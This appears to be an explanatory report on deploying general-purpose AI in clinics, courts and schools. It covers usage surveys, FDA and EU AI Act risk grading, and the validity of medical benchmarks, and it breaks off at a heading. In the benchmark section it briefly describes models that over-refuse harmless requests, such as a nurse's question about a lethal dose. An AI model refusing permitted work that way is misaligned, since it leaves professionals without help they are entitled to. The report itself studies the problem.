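# Conditions for deploying general AI models in healthcare, law and education

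## General-purpose models in clinics, courts and classrooms

A general-purpose model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can use for many tasks its developer did not specify. The best known are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The same model can summarize a patient's chart, look for precedents in a contract dispute and explain long division to a ten-year-old without being rebuilt for each task. Doctors, lawyers and teachers already use these models at work, and patients and pupils use them too. A wrong answer can injure someone, lose a case or leave a child a year behind. It therefore matters what developers, and the hospitals, firms and schools that adopt the models, have to show before anyone relies on the output.

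### From model to deployed system

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model mainly by its range, meaning that it performs many distinct tasks competently and that others can build it into many kinds of product. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) put more weight on training in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. An older, task-specific system learns one job from examples of that job, such as photographs of moles labelled with the correct diagnosis. A language model learns from ordinary text, and its only task at first is to predict missing words or the next word. Through this training it develops an internal representation of how words relate, which is also useful for tasks it wasn't trained to do. Developers then train the model further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers, which improves its performance on particular tasks but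 leaves the underlying representation in place.

To answer a question, the model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for each token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Current models often produce long intermediate working before answering, and they can call on a search engine or a calculator, but they generate the working and the calls through the same loop. No step in this loop checks whether a sentence is true, and a plausible invention can read as fluently as a well-known fact. A false or invented statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. The standard legal example is a citation to a case that does not exist, with a convincing volume and page number.

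Almost everyone who uses a general AI model in a hospital or court uses it as part of a deployed system, which combines the model with instructions, documents, tools, an interface and checks. An assistant for discharge notes might consist of a model, a page of formatting instructions, access to the patient's record, a filter that flags unusual doses, and a screen where a doctor has to sign. Many deployed systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input, so that the model doesn't answer from its training alone. Legal research products typically search a database of cases this way. Retrieval gives users something to check the answer against, but it doesn't eliminate hallucination, because the search can return the wrong passage and the model can misstate the right one.

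Two products built on the same model can behave differently, so testing the model alone shows only part of how either product will behave. Responsibility is also split between the developer, who trains the model, and the deployer (a hospital, law firm, school or product company), who puts it to use. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the term "provider" for whoever makes the model available to others, and notes that under the AI Act a deployer who modifies a model heavily enough can also become a provider.

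### Who uses them

The most recent detailed counts come from the United States. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons (*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026). A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. An earlier poll by the health research group KFF, from February and March, found a similar share, 32% (SSRS, *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*, 2026). About half of American adults do not use chatbots for anything (Pew Research Center, 2026), so roughly two in three of those who do must be asking about their health.

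The summary of the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports that over 80% of doctors use AI professionally. The exact figure, 81%, covers "any awareness or use" and includes 9% of doctors who were unsure which AI uses their practice offers. A more reliable figure is 72%, the share who had built at least one of 17 listed uses into their practice by early 2026, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. Even this probably overstates the use of general-purpose models, because task-specific software also does some of the 17 jobs, such as predicting health risks. Reading and paperwork are the most common uses, with 39% of doctors using AI to summarise research and standards of care and 30% to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, compared with 17% who use it to assist diagnosis.

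AI use among Texas lawyers rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026, according to the State Bar of Texas' *Texas Attorneys' AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026). Of the lawyers who use AI, 63% use ChatGPT, a general consumer product, while 30% use the most popular specialist tool. Other surveys found higher rates of use. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) surveyed more than 700 lawyers, and Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) found that 70% of law-firm attorneys use AI at least weekly.

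Judges are more cautious. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60% of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and they tended to use specialist legal tools. The judges who replied may well have had stronger views about AI than the majority who did not.

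In education, estimates of student AI use differ widely. Schwartz and Diliberti (2026), in *More Students Use AI for Homework*, tracked students from middle school to college for the research organisation RAND. The share using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% that December, according to MeriTalk's *AI Use for Homework Jumps, Schools Urged to Clarify Rules* (2026). The figure in Stanford's AI Index is four in five US students, according to Constantin (2026) in *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear*.

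*Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports that 59% of teachers used AI over the previous year. *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (GovTech, 2026) gives 85% for the 2024–25 school year, citing the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reports that educators' use held steady over the past year, so the gap must come largely from how the pollsters chose their samples and worded their questions. Either figure is best read as showing that most teachers use AI at least sometimes.

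AI use is much more common than guidance on it. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Ash and Senseman, 2026) reports that only 18% of 2,069 US public school teachers surveyed had received formal guidance from administrators on how to use AI tools. Many courts also lack training, and 45.5% of the judges who responded to Jaitley and colleagues said their court administration had offered none on AI. Some parents want to keep the models out of schools altogether, and *Most Parents Want Students to Use AI in School* (Rubin) mentions recent campaigns for school bans in New York City and Los Angeles.

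### What makes a use high-stakes

Most of what clinicians, lawyers and teachers do with a model carries little risk. A clumsy draft of a newsletter to parents takes five minutes to fix. A use is high-stakes when an error can seriously harm someone's health, rights or prospects and may be hard to reverse. Two other factors matter besides severity and reversibility. An error is more likely to get through if the user can't check the answer, and it is less fair to leave the risk with the person who would be harmed if that person didn't choose the tool.

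PBS's *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (2026) describes Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old Texan who takes weight-loss injections and asks ChatGPT about her symptoms instead of calling her doctor. She chose the tool freely, and its answers probably do no harm most of the time. But in the rare case that a symptom is serious, she has no good way to tell that a reassuring answer is wrong, and the delay in getting care may cause permanent harm.

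A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents can look up each case in minutes. If the lawyer skips that step and files a brief citing a case that does not exist, much of the harm may fall on the client, who could not have judged the research and may never have known that a model did it.

In schools, the person harmed by a model's mistake often has the least say in its use. For example, teachers might use a model to mark the essays that decide who enters an advanced class. A pupil who gets an unfair mark did not choose the marker, may never learn of the mistake, and cannot get back a year spent outside the class. A teacher could check the mark by reading the essay, but reading every essay would take up the time the model was meant to save.

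The same model can be used in clinics, courts and classrooms and also to write a newsletter, so it makes little sense to call a model high-stakes or low-stakes in itself. Engineers commonly define risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) conclude in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that if the severity is fixed, the only way to limit the risk is to limit how often failures happen. An error rate that is tolerable in a newsletter can therefore be far too high for drug doses.

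### Models as infrastructure

People treat a model as infrastructure when they build on it without checking each output. Hospitals treat electricity this way, relying on the supplier's standards, meters and a backup generator instead of testing the voltage before every operation. Lawyers already use the word "infrastructure" for AI. *ABA report finds AI is rapidly impacting the legal profession* (Karabin, 2026) links to a post about an American Bar Association task force whose title describes AI as moving from experiment to infrastructure. Hospitals are moving toward treating AI as infrastructure too. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) gathers five health-system leaders' reactions to a new link between ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic, whose software holds many hospitals' patient records.

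Building on a model in this way is easy because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a company can adapt an existing model without knowing how the original developer built it, and the developer need not know what the adaptation is for. As a result, quite possibly nobody sees the whole chain.

The drawback of many professionals using the same model is that one fault can reach all of them at once. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 doctors face the same question, and each independently has a 2% chance of getting it wrong. About 20 will be wrong, and the number will nearly always be between 10 and 30. If all 1,000 instead copy the answer from one model that is wrong on 2% of questions, the average is still 20 wrong doctors per question, but all of them are wrong on 2% of questions and none are wrong on the rest. Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. Two independent doctors will both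 be wrong on one question in 2,500, but two who copy the same model will both be wrong on one in 50, as often as either of them alone.

In practice, a model's errors are only partly shared across clinics, because it gives varying answers to the same question and doctors sometimes overrule it. Doctors' own errors are not fully independent either, since they read the same textbooks. A shared fault can also be easier to correct, because a developer who finds it can repair it for everyone, while retraining a thousand doctors takes longer. Until someone finds the fault, though, it produces wrong answers that agree with each other, and people usually take agreement as a sign that an answer is right.

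Shared faults also tend to harm the same people repeatedly. Raman and colleagues give the example of speech recognition, which makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. If courts use it to transcribe testimony, those mistakes enter the official record and affect the same group of witnesses in every courtroom that uses the software, whereas a careless human stenographer affects only one courtroom at a time.

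Faults in ordinary software have already had serious consequences in hospitals and courts. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, including those in hospitals. Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, showed false shortfalls in branch accounts, and courts convicted hundreds of the people who ran the branches. Bloomfield and Rushby count both cases among system failures, in which components interact in ways nobody anticipated or a fault in one component escalates. The Horizon failure also involved prosecutors and courts, who accepted the software's output as sound.

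### Why older software assurance fits badly

Engineers can make software that people trust with their lives, such as the software in aircraft and railway signals. They aim for dependability, which is justified confidence that a system will keep performing acceptably across the conditions in which people use it. Assurance is the work of justifying that confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the target for the most critical systems is typically less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot feasibly establish such a low rate, so engineers also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design removes them. They lack that understanding of AI. Developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment, through training, and its inner workings are too opaque to justify the same confidence.

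General-purpose models are also harder to test. A conventional dose calculator takes a drug, a weight and an age and returns a number. Its designers can list the permitted inputs, try the extremes and compare each result with the correct one. Evaluators can test task-specific AI in much the same way. Wang and colleagues list three properties that make it testable: the obvious thing to test is the job the developer trained the system for; evaluators can test only the inputs that job involves; and a second team with the same data can reproduce the result.

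A general-purpose model has no listable set of inputs, no single correct output and no clear definition of failure, at least until someone chooses a particular use for it. Users can type anything. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible messages of 100 tokens, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, the sensible ones are still far too many to list. The same question can produce different answers on different days, and several differently worded answers may all be right. In dependability engineering, a system fails when it departs from its specified or expected behaviour, but nobody has written a specification for "help this pupil with her essay".

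Bloomfield and Rushby propose trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler guards that engineers can verify. This works best where someone can define unacceptable outputs in advance. Guards can easily catch a dose above the permitted maximum, but they cannot easily catch a weak legal argument or an explanation that leaves a child confused.

Nobody has such assurance for doctors or lawyers, who also take open-ended questions and whose inner workings are no less opaque. This suggests that "less than one failure in a billion" is the wrong standard for most of what a chatbot does. But professions rely on examinations, supervised practice and liability, and one practitioner's mistake mostly affects only that practitioner's patients or clients. Mistakes by a model that thousands of practitioners share are not contained in this way.

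To rely on a general-purpose model in clinics, courts or classrooms, people have to grade its uses by risk, measure what it can do and how dependably, and test the deployed system with real users. They also have to limit what it may do, find out what they can about how it reaches its answers, and have competent people review its work at points where they will catch errors. After launch, someone has to monitor the system through each update and take responsibility for the harm when it fails. These steps take time, and models may change faster than anyone can check them.

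## Grading uses by risk

The stakes depend on the use, not the model, so it makes sense to grade each use separately and describe it narrowly: who reads the output, what they are likely to do with it, what happens if it is wrong, and whether anyone checks it first. For example, "summarising medical text" is too vague to grade, but "summarising a patient's stay for the doctor who will sign the discharge papers" is specific enough. A product with several uses, such as an app that books appointments and also suggests insulin doses, needs a separate grade for each.

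The risk grade determines how much evidence a deployer needs before launch and how closely people have to supervise the system afterwards. Evidence and supervision can partly replace each other. Suppose a hospital will tolerate one harmful error in 10,000 uses. If a doctor reads every output and catches nine in ten harmful errors, the model can make one harmful error in 1,000 uses. Without the doctor, the model can make only one in 10,000, and showing that takes roughly ten times as many test cases. To rely on the doctor, the hospital also needs evidence that the doctor catches nine in ten.

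### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and some medical software, published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper proposes a way to grade generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. It has no legal force, and the FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. It proposes no change of policy and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

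The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices grew out of a public advisory meeting in November 2024 and puts 26 questions to readers over 30 pages, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics sells regulatory services to makers of these devices and argued for some of the same ideas at that meeting, so its account is well informed but not neutral. Binding rules may be years away. The FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the key guidance followed years later, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

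The FDA received more than 500 comments on generative AI medical devices, and the advice varied widely, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. The commenters included patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the devices' safety (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the FDA's way of organising risk but asks for objective criteria, with worked examples, so that companies grade similar devices the same way (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026).

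### Two axes

The FDA's grid has two axes. The first is how independently a function acts, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions along it:

- The function gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke.
- It gives information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
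- It takes action under a clinician's supervision, for instance by prescribing a drug.
- It takes action with no supervision.

The second axis is how much harm follows if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Risk rises along both.

The FDA's examples show why the grid needs more than one axis. Innolitics reports that suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust a background dose of insulin, ranks high, even though all three only provide information. Among functions that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, a treatment that can cause fatal bleeding in a patient who shouldn't have it.

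Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the axes with ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The match is only partial. Harm occurs only if the system makes an error and nobody stops it in time. Independence makes it less likely that someone will stop an error, but does not affect how often the system makes one. A developer can therefore use a position on the grid to determine how low the error rate has to be, but has to test the system to find out whether it achieves that rate.

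Risk also depends on who uses the tool. The FDA is considering whether tools for patients carry more risk, because patients are less able to judge an answer, and it asks a similar question about generalist doctors using tools in a specialist's field, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Crowell & Moring add that laboratory tests and measurements may also rank higher on the consequences axis, since users often can't verify them.

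The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to treating patient tools as riskier by default. It points out that a tool that gathers information for a later appointment is very different from one that recommends changing a dose today. That is right, but it justifies a lower risk rating for few of the chatbots patients now use, because usually no clinician reviews the answer before the patient acts on it.

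The FDA counts both missed cases and false alarms as errors in tools that decide whether someone needs care. A chatbot that sends everyone with chest pain to hospital would miss no heart attacks, but it would fill emergency departments with healthy people, and users would eventually stop believing it.

Covington notes that the FDA has not specified how much evidence each region of the grid requires, with options ranging from benchmark tests to prospective clinical studies. It is also unclear how the grid fits with the existing Classes I to III for medical devices.

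### Disclaimers and long conversations

Chatbots often end a medical answer with a line such as "talk to your doctor". Innolitics interprets the paper to mean that this line does not make the answer less directive. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) says more cautiously that it "may not", and Crowell & Moring treat the question as one the FDA is still considering.

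The firmer reading is more convincing. Suppose a man with chest pain reads that it sounds like heartburn, that an antacid should help and that he should talk to his doctor if he is worried. He will probably take the antacid and stay at home, so the advice to talk to his doctor barely changes his risk. Careful phrasing doesn't help much either. As Hall Render explains, making an answer more specific or personal can make it more directive, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should". A disclaimer would deserve some credit if a trial showed that people who saw it called a doctor before acting.

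A conversation can move from a low-risk use to a high-risk one message by message. A woman asks what statins do, then whether they cause muscle pain, then mentions that her legs ache, and finally asks whether to skip tonight's tablet. The answers progress from general information to directing her treatment, although no single step looks like a change of purpose.

The FDA is therefore looking at how to assess risk over realistic conversations. If each reply has an independent 2% chance of directing action, about a third of 20-reply conversations will contain at least one that does, but a developer who tests only single questions would see the problem in only about one test in 50. A cautious grader would base the grade on the most directive point that ordinary conversations reach, unless the developer can show that the system reliably stops short of it.

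### The European list

In the EU's AI Act, legislators listed the uses that count as high-risk, and a system either falls under one of them or doesn't.

Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, software is high-risk if product law classes it as a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. This covers most software meant to inform diagnosis or treatment. Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, adds emergency patient triage and decisions by public authorities on who is eligible for healthcare services.

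In the justice system, the high-risk uses are those where AI helps a judge, or someone acting for a judge, to research or interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. Similar uses in alternative dispute resolution are also high-risk. A private lawyer's use of AI for research is not, nor is its use for purely administrative court work such as removing names from judgments.

In education, the list covers admissions, evaluating what students have learned, deciding what level of education someone can receive, and monitoring tests for cheating. It does not cover explaining a topic or drafting a worksheet.

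Annex III has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person's own assessment. The exception never applies to systems that profile individuals.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but legislators postponed them. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed them by 16 months for Annex III uses, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The duties themselves, including risk management and human oversight, did not change. Other high-risk systems, chiefly AI in regulated products such as medical devices, have until August 2028. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

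A European school can currently use a model to mark final exams without meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, though data protection law still applies. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues instead that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and gave the EU more time.

### Six uses of one model

The FDA designed its grid for medical devices, but both axes also make sense in law and education. The placements below are judgements, and another grader might put some of them one step higher or lower.

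| Use | How independently it acts | Harm if wrong | Overall risk | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a discharge summary for a doctor to sign | Mostly non-directive | Moderate to severe | Medium | Usually not |
| Advising a patient on chest pain | Action-directing | Severe | High | Yes, if sold as a medical device for this purpose |
| Searching case law for a lawyer | Non-directive | Moderate | Low to medium | No |
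| Telling a tenant an eviction deadline | Action-directing | Severe | High | No |
| Tutoring practice problems | Mildly directive | Limited | Low | Usually not |
| Marking a final exam | Action-taking | Severe for some students | High | Yes |

A model-drafted discharge summary would carry a higher risk grade if nobody had to sign it. A draft that omits a blood thinner from the medication list could lead the patient's next doctor to stop the drug. Hall Render notes that this kind of clinical documentation may fall outside the FDA's authority in the United States, in which case the hospital has to grade the risk itself.

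The risk grade for the eviction deadline is perhaps the least obvious, because a date looks like plain information. A tenant who reads that she has 14 days to respond, when she has seven, may lose her home without a hearing. She can't easily check the answer, much as a patient can't check a laboratory result. A lawyer who uses the same model to search case law is looking for a similar kind of fact, but can check it by reading the case.

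AI exam marking is supervised if a teacher reads the essays and confirms each mark. A teacher who approves 150 marks in ten minutes can't have read the essays, so the system is autonomous in practice, regardless of the school's policy.

### Borderline cases

A tutoring tool is harder to grade once it assesses the student. The AI Act's education category includes evaluating learning outcomes to steer someone's learning. It probably covers a tutor that tests a pupil each week and moves her to an easier course, but probably not one that only offers hints on fractions. Many products will fall between the two. On the grid, the risk rises gradually as more of the pupil's schooling depends on the result, whereas the Act's list imposes all its duties once a product falls within the category. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce worries that sharp boundaries in the FDA's grid encourage manufacturers to design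 around the boundary instead of the risk, a concern that applies more strongly to a list.

In other cases the risk depends on who reads the output. US law already excludes some decision-support software from device regulation if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation, and Arnold & Porter see the same idea in the FDA's paper. A cardiologist may be able to check a recommendation that comes with its reasons, but a patient reading the same text probably can't.

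Therapy chatbots are harder to grade because the severity of an error depends on the patient, whom the developer doesn't know. FDA advisers considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for people with major depression who didn't want traditional therapy. They were reluctant to recommend it without a clinician's oversight for higher-risk patients, including children and people at risk of suicide, RAPS reports. A developer could seek approval only for adults with milder depression, but the system would then have to recognise when someone outside that group is using it, which is itself a high-stakes task.

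It can be unclear whether a product counts as generative AI. A government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. But Innolitics cites a device from the company UpDoc, built on a language model, that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The two accounts probably differ because UpDoc's language model only conducts the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines what happens next. Grading by function handles this case fairly well, because the model's function is to record the patient's answers correctly and its grade depends on what the protocol would do with an incorrect one.

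### Purposes nobody declares

A more serious objection is that the most widely used systems fall outside legal grading. The FDA regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, which depends on its intended use. Grading under the AI Act also depends on the purpose the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. A general chatbot whose developer claims no medical, legal or educational purpose can therefore stay outside both schemes. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's purview, though about a third of American adults use chatbots for health. A start-up's symptom checker could need FDA authorisation to give the same answer about chest pain that a general chatbot built on the same model can give without it.

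This gives companies a reason to keep their claims vague. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, says most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

Regulators could grade a system by what it foreseeably does, whatever its label. Crowell & Moring think the FDA is already moving that way, and advise companies that had assumed their tools were exempt to check again. This approach needs a limit, because a medical encyclopaedia also affects what patients do, and few people would want the FDA to approve each entry. Using the activity axis, regulators could reasonably leave alone general explanations, such as an encyclopaedia's description of angina, and grade a chatbot's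 ability to tell a particular man who has just described his symptoms whether to go to hospital tonight.

The AI Act closes part of the gap by putting duties on deployers. A school that adopts a general chatbot to mark exams has changed the system's intended purpose to a high-risk one, so the Act treats the school as a provider, with a provider's obligations once they apply. This covers institutions but not a tenant or patient using AI at home, because the Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. Rules that apply whatever the purpose still give them some protection. Since August 2026 the Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, Mills notes, but knowing that doesn't help anyone judge whether an answer about chest pain is right.

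Hospitals, courts and schools can grade their own uses without waiting for a regulator. When people use a model privately, only the developer can see how often they ask about chest pain or eviction, and how far the answers go in telling them what to do. A regulator would therefore need access to the developer's usage data to grade these uses.

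## Measuring what a model can do

After grading a use by risk, a hospital, court or school needs to know whether the model is good enough for that use. Most published evidence comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Its makers choose the tasks, write down what counts as a good answer, run the models, grade the answers and report a score. A mistake at any of these steps can give a high score to a model that would do the real job badly.

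### Choosing the tasks

The first medical benchmarks for language models were sets of exam questions, such as MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam. Exam questions are easy to reuse because experts have already written the answers and a computer can check the model's choices against them. But an exam question includes the relevant facts, and one of its options is always right. A doctor has to work out which facts to ask for, and the patient may have two illnesses or none. Bar exam questions have the same weakness, because lawyers usually have to pick out the legally important facts themselves. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) treats exam scores as an early signal that reflects factual recall more than usefulness at work.

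Such shortcuts are common well beyond medicine. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and more than a quarter took at least some of their items from whatever data was at hand. Convenient data can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. For example, people who write a maths exam that bans calculators choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so the exam is a poor test of how well a model handles awkward numbers.

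Even real cases can reveal the answer. McKinney and colleagues warn against including information that nobody would have had when the decision was made. If a test of sepsis detection uses records that already mention the antibiotics, the model only has to detect that a doctor suspected an infection.

### What the score measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A spelling test has high construct validity for spelling but very little for writing. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe traits such as personality directly and have to infer them from people's answers.

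Language models raise the same problem, because nobody can observe "reasoning" or "safety" directly. Bean and colleagues found that 78% of the benchmark papers they reviewed defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the test measured what it was meant to. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many benchmarks released by companies, which may be better or worse.

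Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two good tests of reasoning should rank the models in much the same order (convergent validity), and a test of something else should agree with them less (discriminant validity). Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks failed the second condition, because they agreed with each other about as closely as reasoning benchmarks agreed among themselves. One possible cause is that some models are better at everything, and they did not adjust for general ability. Either way, a hospital that sees a high score for "medical reasoning" can't assume that the score measures anything separate from knowledge.

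The results for bias are more worrying for courts and schools. BBQ is a benchmark of social bias that includes questions with too little information to answer. One item says that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might pick John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly, and a prejudiced model that reasons well can still get the item right. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than rankings on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models. A court would learn little from that result about whether a model treats witnesses alike.

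A benchmark's scoring format also affects how it ranks models. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, having the same scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as having the same subject. But some benchmarks seem to measure something distinct. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, and over-refusal benchmarks measure this. A nurse who asks about a lethal dose to avoid giving one needs a model that does well on both refusal and over-refusal benchmarks.

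### Leaked and worn-out tests

Developers train models on text from the internet, which can include the test questions and answers. This is called contamination, and it lets a model score well by remembering answers. GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, was probably contaminated. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions. A benchmark can also lose its value without contamination, because developers keep the techniques that raise its score, and some of these help with little else.

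Test makers can defend against contamination by keeping some questions private, writing new ones regularly, or planting a unique string of characters in the test files so that developers can filter them out and others can detect a leak. Private questions work only if someone compares the results on them with the results on the public ones. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, published 30% of their medical cases and kept 70% private. They then deliberately gave one model the published answers and trained another on them. Both models got nearly perfect scores on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems being evaluated showed that gap, which is good evidence that their scores did not come from memorising the public cases.

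A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so near the top that it can no longer separate them. Desai and colleagues dropped four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model barely beat the median one. Wu and colleagues describe the traditional tests of medical knowledge as saturated too. A saturated exam is still useful for ruling out a weak model, but a hospital can't use it to choose between two strong ones.

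Small differences in score can also be due to chance. If a model gets 85 of 100 questions right, the 95% margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so another model that gets 80 right may be just as good. With 1,000 questions, the margin shrinks to about two points. Only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Average accuracy can also mislead when a condition is rare. In an example from McKinney and colleagues, a condition appears in 5% of medical notes, so a model that always answers "no" is 95% accurate but misses every case.

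### Grading open answers

About four in five of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review score at least some answers by exact match, which requires the output to be identical to the answer key. That works for "B" or "42" but not for a discharge summary or feedback on an essay. Older software for grading text counts the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference answer, so it penalises correct answers that are worded differently. Later methods compare meanings, but McKinney and colleagues warn that they can still miss a "not" or a wrong number.

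The main alternative is a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should or should not contain. OpenAI's HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues released in May 2025, is the best-known medical example. It has 5,000 health conversations, each with its own criteria written by a pool of 262 doctors, with positive points for good content and negative points for bad. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the answer's total points divided by the maximum possible.

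Suppose a man describes chest pain. The rubric might give ten points for telling him to call an ambulance, five for asking about other symptoms and five for plain language, and take away eight for suggesting an antacid first. An answer that suggests an antacid, then an ambulance if the pain persists, might lose the eight points and not earn the ten. But an answer that recommends both at once in plain language gets 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points out of 20, or 35%. An answer that never mentions an antacid but earns only the points for plain language scores lower, at 25%. A hospital therefore can't tell from the average score how often a model gives dangerous advice.

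When HealthBench was released, OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 60%. The best score on a harder subset, HealthBench Hard, was 32%. These figures show how difficult the test was in 2025, but they are weak evidence about current models, which are several generations newer.

Having experts grade every answer is slow and expensive. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia and Sidulova, 2025) describes the choice between benchmarks, human graders and model graders as a trade-off between rigour, practicality and scale. Model graders are now common in medical research. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 studies that used them. When researchers compared model graders with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a lot between tasks. Model graders may favour the first of two answers, longer answers,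 fluent but weak reasoning, and answers from related models. Researchers can reduce these biases by shuffling the order of answers, hiding which model wrote each one and controlling for length.

Model judges can also disagree with each other. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) asked five models to score 2,849 medical answers from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm. One judge's scores for social harm were about twice the panel's average, while another's scores for informational harm, such as factual errors, were 40% of the average. *No-Harm-Jury* uses the median of the five scores so that one extreme judge can't decide the result. This doesn't remove every bias, and one of the five judges was the model that wrote the answers.

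Wu and colleagues' grader agreed with doctors much more closely, with a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The doctors' agreement with each other was 0.78. Wu and colleagues used different models, which may explain part of the difference, but they also gave the grader an easier question. Whether an answer recommends a particular blood test is close to a matter of fact, while rating an answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1 depends on standards that each judge has to supply. It therefore seems wise to have experts decide in advance what an answer should be checked for, and to use the model only to check whether it is there.

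### NOHARM

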